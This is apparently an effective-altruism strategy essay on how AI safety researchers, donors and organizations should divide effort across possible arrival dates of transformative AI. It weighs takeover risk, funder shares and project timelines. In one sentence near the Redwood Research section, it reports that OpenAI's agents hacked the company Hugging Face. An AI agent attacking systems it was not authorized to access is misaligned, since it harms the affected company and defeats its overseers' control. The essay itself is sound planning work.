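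If transformative AI arrived by 2027, one of today's leading US companies would very likely have built it. Progress would be very fast, because better software alone could drive it, and governments would have had little time to adopt AI or agree on binding rules. The AI safety community would be rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money well in time. If transformative AI arrived around 2035, the leader would probably still be American, but today's companies might have fallen behind, and institutions would have had a decade to get used to AI. If it arrived around 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation would probably be slower than in either earlier case.

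MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of doing good. One is to make it less likely that AI takes over. The other is to improve the future that follows if it doesn't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of each is a product:

*value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of a future without takeover*

*value of improving the future = improvement × chance of avoiding takeover*

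The usual argument for working on short dates is that fewer people will have had time to prepare and the risk of AI takeover is higher. Both reasons concern how much risk someone can remove, not how good the future would be afterwards, which could also depend on the date. To estimate that, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the chances of clearing four hurdles on the way to a future close to the best possible one. Each chance assumes that the world has avoided AI takeover and cleared the hurdles listed above it. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second.

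| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four, as the note gives it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

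Both authors rate the middle date best. If transformative AI arrives very early, a few people might seize power before institutions can react. One set of guesses puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22 percent on the short timeline, 10 percent on the medium and 7 percent on the long. If it arrives late, China is more likely to dominate, which both authors think would make extreme concentration of power much more likely.

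A future without takeover is worth 29 percent more on Taylor's figures, and 54 percent more on MacAskill's, if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027. Forethought rounds these figures to a range of 30 to 50 percent. The advantage of 2035 over 2045 is larger, at 93 percent for Taylor and 58 percent for MacAskill. However, Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, which would reduce the 93 percent to about 75 percent.

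This implies that, leaving aside how likely each date is, people should prefer to work on the 2027 case if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30 to 50 percent more in that case than in the 2035 case. For example, someone who could remove one percentage point of risk in the 2035 case would need to remove about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Accounting for probabilities moves the break-even point much further. If 2027 stands for all short dates and 2035 for all medium ones, a person who puts 15 percent on short dates and 30 percent on medium ones should work on short dates only if they could remove 2.6 to 3.1 times as much risk there as on medium ones. Someone who puts 60 percent on short dates and 25 percent on medium ones should work on short dates even if they could remove only about two-thirds as much. So differences in forecasts matter more here than the difference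 in how good the future would be. Differences between people may matter more still. An adviser whom a developer's leadership already trusts could plausibly remove three times as much risk on short dates as on medium ones, while a new student might not manage even two-thirds as much.

MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to three kinds of actor:

- Researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start work immediately should focus on short dates when they aim to prevent takeover. If AI comes soon, the shortage will probably be of capable people and not of money.
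- Funders with the same aim should look closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is no time to build organizations or train staff, and on later dates money may also buy large amounts of AI labor.
- People who want to improve the future without takeover should tentatively focus on dates around 2045, because the world is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare.

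The last piece of advice is tentative because the authors can't tell whether work to improve the future would achieve more if transformative AI arrives later. People would by then understand the problems better and have more resources, but they would probably have less influence over AI projects. Many members of the AI safety community now work at leading AI companies or collaborate with them, and they would find it harder to influence a government project or a Chinese one. Still, under this advice, two equally experienced people at the same institute who share a forecast could be suited to preparing for different dates. A specialist in controlling misaligned systems might prepare for transformative AI arriving next year, while a colleague works on how a society with very advanced AI could remain open to new moral ideas.

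The inputs are mostly guesses, and the authors call several of their figures "illegible guesses". They think that estimates made on another day, or a slightly different model, could easily make the 2027 future look best. Before the exercise, they expected later dates to come out ahead. Their estimates of the chance of a near-best future after early arrival differ almost fivefold, mostly because Taylor thinks it much more likely that people with good enough values will have power. This difference mostly cancels out when each author compares one date with another.

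If the 2027 future were as good as the 2035 one, the advice to experienced people would be stronger and the advice to funders weaker. More important, Forethought's calculation gives a break-even point but doesn't estimate how much takeover risk an experienced researcher could remove in 2027 or in 2035. MacAskill and Taylor are therefore relying on judgment when they say such people plausibly reach the break-even point.

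The note's advice also fits fewer people than it did in January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. That date is now less than thirteen months away, so someone who would need a year to find a job and learn it can no longer do much about that scenario. The advice to work on it now fits mainly people who already have relevant jobs.

### When skills and forecasts point to different dates

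People may be best suited to work on a date they think less important. In *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018), Denise Melchin considered a similar conflict between causes. In her example, Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important problem but has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina thinks AI is far more important but has trained in economics and campaigned for farm animals. Melchin argued that Allison should work on AI and Bettina on factory farming, because each cause would then get the person better suited to it.

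The same argument can apply to dates. Suppose that Cara would do 2 units of good if she prepares for early AI and it arrives early, or 6 if she prepares for late AI and it arrives late. Dev's numbers are the reverse, 6 and 2. Cara thinks early arrival has an 80 percent chance, and Dev thinks it has a 20 percent chance. If both follow their forecasts, Cara prepares for early arrival and Dev for late, and each expects their combined work to do 2 units of good. If they swap, each expects it to do 6, and neither has to change their forecast.

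But the swap has to be mutual. If Cara moves to long dates and Dev stays put, she expects their combined work to do 1.6 units of good, which is less than before. One reader of Melchin's essay objected to one-sided moves on similar grounds, and advised people to accept only explicit trades on good terms. Another reader pointed out that career trades are hard to undo. One partner might gain experience in operations, which is useful almost anywhere, while the other gains deep knowledge of a subject they consider secondary. If the first then pulls out, the second is stuck with that specialty.

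But Cara and Dev may not need a trade. Unlike Allison and Bettina, they want the same thing and disagree only about a fact. If they compared evidence and both settled on even odds, Cara would choose long dates and Dev short ones without trading. Some people who replied to Melchin made a related point about causes. They argued that people with shared values should do whatever adds most, and that discussing which problem matters more may be better than trading.

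Melchin considered two objections. The first was that people don't make such swaps. She thought this objection had more merit than people realize, because few will take up a cause they favor less if they expect others not to do the same. The second was that people need to believe in their work to do it well. She thought motivation was more flexible than that, since many people in her community had already changed causes. One reader, who worked on pandemic risk despite considering AI the bigger danger, found this kind of compromise easier between causes that both seem very important. That is encouraging for swaps between short and long dates, because someone who makes one is still working on AI safety. But someone who expects transformative AI before a new doctoral program could enroll its first students may still find it hard to spend 2027 planning one.

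*My mistakes on the path to impact* (Melchin, 2020) illustrates the risk of cooperating too vaguely. Melchin put loyalty to the effective altruism community above any concrete goal of her own. After her degree she applied for only about seven jobs in a year, all at organizations connected with the community, and she spent more than two years unemployed or underemployed. She concluded that putting cooperation first had been wrong, or at least wrong without a very concrete plan. Her experience counts against leaving a useful short-date job just because "the field" needs more people on long dates, though not against an arranged swap, in which both people know what work they will do. Someone considering leaving such a job should first find a specific post, preferably with a supervisor and a salary.

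### Finding out what other people could do

Ann and Ben could solve their problem because they knew all four numbers, which hardly anyone does. To judge whether you are good at a job, you need to compare yourself with others who do it. To find your comparative advantage, you also need to know how good those people would be at the other jobs they might do. 80,000 Hours points out that this is difficult even with two jobs, because different people may be affected. If you take the first job, one person may take the second, but if you take the second, someone else may take the first. It therefore advises people to start by ranking jobs by how much good they would do individually, and to change that ranking only as far as the evidence about other people justifies.

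People who know each other can sometimes compare their strengths directly. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague called Matt each considered running the organization or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though, looking only at his own options, he might have done more good by earning.

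Otherwise, an applicant can ask the hiring manager how much better they would be than the next candidate, and what that candidate would do if turned down. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, written by someone who recruits for the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues that applicants should apply and let the employer choose, since they rarely know who else is available. If Ann and Ben both apply for the short-date job, a good employer hires Ann, and Ben learns that he should look elsewhere.

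Organizations' hiring needs are a less useful guide for people planning around long dates. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey that asked the heads of organizations whom they expected to hire in the coming years. Their answers are useful, but a research center that will open in 2033, for example, has no one recruiting for it yet. People who rely on vacancies will hear much more about the jobs that organizations need to fill now.

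They may also compare themselves with the wrong people. Melchin warned that people tend to measure themselves against their friends, who often have the same skills. A good organizer surrounded by brilliant ones may wrongly conclude that the field has enough organizers. A reader replied that the comparison should also include people who haven't joined yet. In the reader's example, C is better than D at both operations and research, but by a wider margin in research. C goes into operations because the community is short of staff there. Later E joins and is better at operations than C, who by then can't easily return to research.

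For short-date work, researchers therefore need to compare themselves only with people who could start almost immediately. For long-date work, the comparison also includes students who have not yet heard of AI safety and may be better at it in ten years than anyone now in the field. Cotton-Barratt applies the idea of comparative advantage to people working at different times. Later researchers will see the concrete problems more clearly, so it often makes sense to leave those problems to them. People working now are better placed to start things that grow, such as research communities and institutions. A researcher who chooses long dates today might therefore do better to found a doctoral program than to write papers that its graduates could write in 2036.

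## How does size change the answer for funders and organizations?

The newcomers in the two-date model specialize because one person hardly changes how crowded the work on either date is. A large foundation changes this a lot, so if it keeps funding work for the later date, the next million dollars will eventually do more good on work for the earlier one.

### Topping up each date

The field's target, still 40 percent for short dates and 60 percent for long ones, does not depend on who pays. A funder who wants the field to reach that target pays for whatever the others leave out:

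*own short-date spending = w(short) × (others' spending + own budget) − others' short-date spending*

If the answer is negative, the funder spends nothing on short dates. If the answer exceeds the funder's budget, the funder spends the whole budget on them. Any money not spent on short dates goes to long dates.

A funder has 50 units of money and thinks the field as a whole should spend 40% on short dates and 60% on long ones. If others spend 35 on short dates and 15 on long ones, the field's total is 100, so the funder should spend 5 on short dates and 45 on long ones. If the others spend 10 and 40 instead, the same funder with the same beliefs should spend 30 and 20.

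Now suppose a donor has 1 unit to give. In the 35/15 field, the short-date target is 40 percent of 51, or 20.4. The others have already passed it, so the whole unit should go to long dates. In the 10/40 field, the others are 10.4 units below the target, so the whole unit should go to short dates.

| Others' spending (short / long) | Funder with 50 units | Donor with 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 35 / 15 | 5 / 45 | 0 / 1 |
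| 10 / 40 | 30 / 20 | 1 / 0 |

A budget is large if it is bigger than the gap it could fill. In the 35/15 field, long dates stay more attractive than short dates until they receive 37.5 more units, so even a funder with 30 units should specialize. In the 10/40 field, short dates stay more attractive only until they receive about 17 more units, so a 30-unit budget is large there.

Size also changes which mistakes do the most harm. If the donor and the funder both ignore what others do in the 35/15 field and divide their money 40/60, the donor loses more than a quarter of the good the money could have done, and the funder loses about 5 percent. Now suppose the others are already balanced, at 20 and 30, and the donor and the funder each put all their money on one date. The donor loses at most about 1.5 percent, while the funder loses 15 percent by choosing long dates and 28 percent by choosing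 short ones.

A large funder can also unbalance the field by itself. If the funder in that balanced field wrongly believes short dates deserve a weight of 0.7, it will spend all 50 units on them and leave the field at 70/30. That split wastes more than a sixth of everyone's effort. A donor with 1 unit and the same wrong belief does almost no harm, so a large funder has much more reason to pay for a second opinion on its forecast.

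### Who is large enough to hedge?

A few grantmakers supply most of the money for AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, lists eleven grantmakers that together expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of that, or 56 percent, down from a little under three-quarters in 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one grantmaker passed it to another.

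The top-up formula shows when each funder should hedge. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directs about 20 percent of the total, leaving 80 percent to others. It should fund both dates only if the others fall short of both targets, which happens when they put between a quarter and a half of their money on short dates. Outside that range, Longview should fund only the date they neglect. The same calculation for other funders gives these ranges:

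| Funder | Expected AI safety giving, 2026 | Share of total | Fund both dates if others put this share on short dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 56% | 0 to 90% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 20% | 25 to 50% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 14% | 30 to 46% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | 6% | 36 to 42% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 2% | 39 to 41% |
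| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | 0.2% | 39.9 to 40.1% |

Coefficient should therefore hedge almost regardless of what the others do. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented weights. If short dates deserved 60 percent of the money instead of 40, its range would run from about 10 to 100 percent. The Long-Term Future Fund should hedge only if the rest of the field is almost perfectly balanced, and even then it gains almost nothing by hedging. The smallest funder in this comparison, the fund behind Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, directed just over $1 million to AI projects in those six months.

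Coefficient Giving hedges across arrival dates. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes a "diversified approach to AI giving" and says the organization has long tried to equalize marginal returns, so that a dollar does about as much good in one fund as in another. The best split in the two-date model meets the same condition. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a team under Claire Zabel plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams work by theme and "hedge across different possible timelines". Zabel's team can therefore focus fully on short timelines while the foundation as a whole stays diversified. Outsiders can't check the balance between timelines, because Coefficient publishes its totals by subject and not by arrival date.

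A large funder is limited by staff time as well as money. The formula assumes that a funder can always buy more work on either date, but the work may not exist yet. Berger writes that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above its usual standard, but that nobody could have made them until its staff had recruited a founder or helped to build the organization. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint, and moving toward short dates uses more of it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff responded to shorter timelines by seeking out people to fill gaps for which no good application had arrived. This takes more work per dollar than judging applications, and they closed an open call for proposals to make room for it.

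This limit may affect the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, more. It has enough money to hedge, but according to the bulletin only two of its staff work on AI safety, and two people can hardly run a separate program for each range of dates. Its $250 million also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so its share of AI safety funding in the narrower sense is smaller than it appears in the table.

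Small donors have an advantage too. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation). One reason is that Good Ventures is badly placed to support some areas and organizations. The estimate deserves some caution because Coefficient wants to attract such donors, and it is about grants in general rather than arrival dates. Still, a donor who learns one neglected area well may find grants that the largest funder has to pass over. 80,000 Hours adds that donors who specialize in different areas can tell each other about the best opportunities, so each benefits from the others' research.

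### The next large donors

The table may soon be out of date. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest charitable organizations in the world.

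Most of this money will probably go to other causes, but even a small share would transform AI safety funding. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public. Five percent of that would exceed everything the grantmakers in the bulletin expect to give this year. A co-founder with an average share of the $112 billion who gave 1 percent of that share to AI safety each year would give $160 million a year, more than Macroscopic Ventures does. An employee who gave $1 million would still be a small donor and should usually pick one range of dates.

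Much of the money can't arrive immediately. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, Pollard reports, and new donors then have to find good grants. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 should expect little of this money to arrive in time.

Existing funders should therefore count the new money mainly as future spending on long dates. Suppose the funder with 50 units in the 35/15 field expects new donors to bring 40 more units, which will be useful only if AI arrives late. Others then provide 35 units for short dates and 55 for long ones, which brings the total to 140 with the funder's own 50. The funder should now spend 21 units on short dates instead of 5. This gives large funders a reason to favor short dates, whereas Forethought advises them to focus closer to 2035 because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. Which reason matters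 more depends on how much good short-date work a funder can still find to fund.

### Saving for a later date

Funders can save money for later years, but researchers can't save their working hours. Saving is mostly a bet that transformative AI will arrive late, since money still unspent when it arrives may come too late to help. Savings still have some value if it arrives soon, as long as there is enough warning to spend them. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it, but the institute will need longer than that to hire anyone.

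At a 7 percent annual return, $100 grows to $184 in nine years. A grant made now for long-date work should therefore do at least as much good as a grant 1.84 times as large would do in 2035. Grants that help a field grow can pass this test easily. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient, MATS now takes about 100 at a time, several times a year, and over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS is one of the funder's greatest successes, and it also needed more money and a great deal of work, so the average early grant surely does less good per dollar.

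The prospect of new donors makes saving even less attractive. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving considers money received today worth more than money that arrives in two years. It also wants to build organizations now that can use the new donors' money well later. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues similarly that funding matters now even if much more is coming. Coefficient has acted on the same reasoning in global health, where it and Good Ventures are spending faster because they expect much more philanthropic money in the coming years (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Coefficient's commitments to technical, security and field-building work in AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and they are on course to pass $1 billion this year.

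### Investing in AI companies

A funder that saves could use "mission hedging", which here means buying shares that rise when AI advances quickly. If safety work becomes more urgent at such times, the funder will have more money when each dollar does more good.

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay based on data up to 2022, tests this idea by examining whether a funder should move its next dollar into AI-linked shares or into an ordinary portfolio chosen for the best return at a given risk. The answer depends on how the value of money changes as AI advances, how unevenly AI advances, and how closely the shares track that progress.

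The shares followed AI progress poorly. Across whole industries over about forty years, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns averaged 0.21. (A correlation of 1 means that the two move in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The author concluded that a simple portfolio of AI-linked shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. At that level, AI progress would account for only about 9 percent of the variation in the portfolio's returns.

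With a hedge this weak, the ordinary portfolio did more good under most sets of assumptions. The essay also includes a version in which wealth simply keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, and there the author found no reasonable inputs that favored the AI shares. The author admits to more or less making up the formulas for how much good money does, and says a different formula could give a different answer.

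Part of the evidence dates from 2022, when most leading AI research happened inside companies such as Google, whose share prices depended mainly on other business. Investors can now buy Anthropic shares directly, and these may follow AI progress more closely, but they have traded for only two weeks, which is too short to tell.

The essay assumes a funder that doesn't own such a hedge yet, but some funders now do, and they have to decide whether to sell it. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and his stake is worth billions, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Pollard notes that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit last year. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are heavily exposed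 to AI.

Funders who hold AI shares have a good case for selling some. The shares would probably do best if AI advances fast, when a funder may have too little time to spend the gains. If AI stalls, the shares could collapse just when work suited to a later arrival of transformative AI is needed. Chen asks how likely AI companies are to lose, say, 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft shared the AI model Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher.

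Another commenter wondered whether a crash would matter much, since money might be less useful in a world where AI had slowed. That may be true for emergency work on the next generation of models, but a doctoral program would still have to pay salaries for ten years. A funder with large AI holdings could sell some of them while prices are high and set the money aside for such programs.

### Buying research from AI systems

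AI systems increasingly do research themselves, so funders can buy research without waiting the years it takes to train people. This weakens one reason to doubt that money can help if transformative AI arrives soon. If these systems keep improving, the same money will buy more research later, which may give funders a reason to hold some of it back for a year or so.

Suppose the amount of research a computing budget can buy doubles every three months. After a year, the same budget would buy 16 times as much. A funder who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a year from now will be too late would still expect to get eight times as much research by waiting. If the amount doubled only once in the year, that funder would expect no gain from waiting. Waiting also makes sense only for money spent on experiments that AI can run, and only if their results will still be useful in a year. A funder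 might therefore pay for new staff and organizations now while holding back part of its computing budget.

Besides efficient experiments, a research program needs people to choose the problems, judge whether the results make real systems safer and persuade AI companies to use them. Berger observes a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labor for safety and a plan for funding it. Coefficient Giving lost several of its longest-serving AI strategists last year, and in March Berger called rebuilding a research team to inform its grants a potential priority. For now, Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

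### Should an organization make one bet or several?

Even a well-funded research organization is a small actor in the two-date model. Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on AI control (ways to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned), is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. That is about 2 percent of the field's annual funding. Redwood should therefore hedge across dates only if the rest of the field is close to balanced.

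A single bet also makes an organization easier to run. Its staff can use what they learn on one project in the next, applicants know what they are joining, and a funder can tell what the next grant would pay for. A second program aimed at other dates would need a second experienced leader, and the field has few of them. Redwood appears to lean toward early arrival. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, argued in the reply to Ord that most people should focus on that case. He also helped with the urgent work of investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

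The AI Futures Project has made its bet more public, since its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, has a year in the title. A specific year gets attention and gives policymakers something definite to plan for. But if 2027 passes uneventfully, critics will remember the title better than the group's probabilities. The group partly protects itself by publicly revising its forecasts every few months, so readers can see its views change before the date arrives.

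Other organizations can avoid much of this risk without running separate programs by choosing one kind of work that is useful whether transformative AI arrives soon or much later. Epoch AI, for example, measures AI progress and publishes the data, which helps governments prepare if transformative AI is close and helps everyone correct their plans if it isn't. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million grant from Coefficient over three years, part of which will fund new work on the economics of AI.

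Redwood and Epoch face a different danger because both depend heavily on Coefficient. If Coefficient changed its forecast or lost much of its money, Redwood would have to replace about $35 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to the entire field in 2026. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value, since much of the new money will come from it.

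Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a research charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The collapse of donor Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business was a costly lesson. Shorb thinks midsize donors have an especially important role.

Organizations whose work assumes transformative AI will arrive late need this protection most. If AI progress slows, the case for their work becomes stronger, but donors who hold AI shares become poorer. A team preparing for next year's models can manage with a two-year grant, but a new doctoral program should try to secure funding for its students' entire training before admitting them.

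## When should a smaller actor look for a neglected range of dates?

Someone with one career or a modest sum to give can't noticeably change how many people and how much money go to any range of dates. In the two-date model, that person does the most good wherever the field is furthest below its target. It is hard, though, to tell a neglected opportunity from one that people have sensibly left alone.

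The model doesn't help with this question, because its results are unreliable where almost nobody is working. In the model, the value of adding one person to a niche is the niche's weight divided by the number of people already there. If a niche deserves a weight of only 0.01 and has one person in it, a newcomer adds 0.01, the same as anywhere in a balanced field of 100. If that one person works on it only a day a month, the newcomer appears to add about twenty times as much. If the niche is empty, the formula gives infinity. Following the formula literally would mean working on any idea that everyone else has rejected.

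### Tests for a gap

The first things to consider are a range's probability and the leverage of working on it, which multiplied together give its weight. A range of dates with a 5 percent chance needs eight times the leverage of one with a 40 percent chance to deserve the same effort. The relevant probability is the chance that transformative AI arrives after the work is ready and before it goes out of date.

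The gap should also have some explanation other than the work being a poor bet, such as a legal restriction on other funders. Forethought notes that supporting candidates for state office or junior national office is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027, because politicians can later move up from those posts to more senior ones. US law bars charitable foundations from backing candidates, so a foundation that agrees with this reasoning can't act on it, but an individual donor can.

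It is a worse sign if capable people have considered an idea and turned it down. If nineteen out of twenty people decline a project, the twentieth may be the one who overestimates it most. That person should ask some of the others why they declined, though the answers aren't always clear. Michael Dickens, who reviewed neglected AI projects for the research organization Rethink Priorities in 2025, recommends political advocacy, even though some people Dickens respects believe it backfires by default. Dickens doesn't understand their reasons and names this as the main worry about the recommendation.

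Many projects also achieve nothing below a certain size. Suppose a new policy group needs two people, one who understands AI and one who knows the officials. Together they would do 10 units of good, and each could do 2 units elsewhere. If one of them starts the group and finds the other, the group adds 8 units, because the partner would have done 2 anyway. A founder with a 30 percent chance of finding a partner can therefore expect to add 2.4 units, slightly more than the 2 the founder gives up. With a 20 percent chance, the expected gain falls to 1.6 units, and the founder would do more good elsewhere.

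Finally, the person has to suit the work. A neglected niche has few experienced people to learn from, so it suits someone who can work without a supervisor. A student who needs training may do better to start in a more crowded area and move later. Anyone who enters a neglected niche should also keep checking that it is still neglected, since other people may have noticed it at the same time.

### Ord's case for slow projects

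Ord thinks the AI safety community probably underrates work that takes five years or more to produce results. *Broad Timelines* lists examples such as founding a research field, doing foundational research, completing a doctorate and climbing the ranks of a government. Quicker projects would achieve more than most of these over the next three years, but the effects of some of them compound over longer periods. In 2009 Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

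Ord picked these successes with hindsight and doesn't count the similar projects that failed. The successes still show how much someone could lose by ruling out every slow project in advance.

Ord nearly made that mistake with *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity, because AGI seemed as if it might come too soon. There was time to write it, and Ord now often meets people who work on those risks because they read it. After it came out, Ord assumed that it was too late for another book, and has since decided that this argument was weaker than it looked. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, wait for publication and let readers respond. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so:

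*share of value left = 1 − chance that AI comes first = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8*

A book that would do 100 units of good if lateness were impossible can still be expected to do 80.

Ord then adds another discount because direct work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes an hour of it more valuable today. Ord says that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The risk of lateness alone means that the book has to be 1.25 times as good as a project that takes effect at once. If neglect also doubles the value of direct work done now, which isn't an extreme assumption, the book has to be 2.5 times as good.

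Ord guesses that when a project taking five to ten years looks like someone's best option before they consider AI timelines, it is still their best option about half the time after they do, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

### The book on a nearer forecast

The result depends heavily on the forecast. The last two columns of the table below show how many times better the book must be than a project that takes effect immediately.

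| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value left | Times better, lateness only | Times better, if direct work now counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 25% | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 20 |

The first row uses Ord's beliefs from early 2026, and the second is close to Greenblatt's. In *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin (2026) reports that Greenblatt sees a 25 percent chance of fully automated AI research and development by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031. On Greenblatt's forecast, a book begun this month would have slightly less than half its value left when it took effect at the end of 2031.

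The November forecasts reduce the book's value more. Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast for white-collar automation, the book loses 35 to 65 percent of its value before 2028, in little more than its first year. The third row assumes that AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by then and that half of the remaining probability falls in the next four years. In that case, a book has to be eight times as good as the quick alternative once neglect counts double, and few people have a slow project that good.

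But others have moved less. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate on 27 November in which Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. The book would take effect three years after the end of 2028, so on Kokotajlo's forecast it keeps less than half its value. On Erdil's forecast it keeps at most four-fifths, but probably more than half, because his median for full automation is 2040. Two well-informed people could therefore value the same book proposal very differently, and a one-year delay by the publisher would matter far more to Kokotajlo than to Erdil.

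Quick projects can also finish too late, which weakens the result. If there is an even chance that AI arrives before 2028, a project that takes a year loses about half its value. Leaving neglect aside, the book in the third row then needs to be only twice as good as that project, though it still needs to be four times as good as something that works immediately.

All these calculations treat the arrival of AI as a deadline. Levin thinks this is wrong, because people will make many of the most important decisions about AI in the years before and after it becomes very capable. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a rough split that puts 15 percent of these decisions' importance before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. If importance is spread evenly within each period, a book that takes effect at the end of 2031 is in time for about 66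 percent of it, well above the share left by Greenblatt's forecast for automated research.

Levin then adjusts for leverage, counting work triple if the important decisions come before 2029 and a third as much if they come after 2036, because work for early dates is more neglected and easier to aim. The four shares become 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent, and the book is in time for only 38 percent. Levin took the multipliers from a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. With multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds, the share after 2036 would be 28 percent instead of 13.

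### Which dates does the field neglect?

Dickens's diagnosis is almost the reverse of Ord's. Dickens argues that the large majority of current AI safety work is most useful if AI is at least two decades away (more than 15 years, in Rethink Priorities' summary of the review), even though AI has a strong chance of arriving within five years. Dickens therefore thinks the field should do less academic research with distant goals and more research that could produce results quickly. According to the summary, non-technical work for short timelines, such as demonstrations for officials and public campaigning, is also short of money. By the summary's quick estimates, implementing safety ideas receives less than a tenth as much funding as research.

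Dickens spent three months on the review and made no serious attempt to measure how work is divided between research and advocacy. The best number in it comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who used LinkedIn data to estimate that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. That supports the claim that advocacy is neglected, but it doesn't show which range of dates is neglected, because Green-Lowe grouped people by type of work and not by date. The situation may also have changed since the review, given the work of Zabel's team at Coefficient Giving.

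Ord and Dickens could both be partly right. Ord has noticed how many people call for work that assumes very short timelines, while Dickens is looking at what people produce, much of which is research that governments and companies would need years to adopt. A researcher can believe that transformative AI is two years away and still write papers that won't matter for ten. If this is common, the field could be doing a great deal of medium-term research while lacking both quick practical work and the slow institution-building that Ord has in mind.

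A third view comes from Levin, who isn't sure that the field is especially far from the leverage-weighted shares of roughly 44 percent of effort on short dates, 43 percent on medium ones and 13 percent on long ones.

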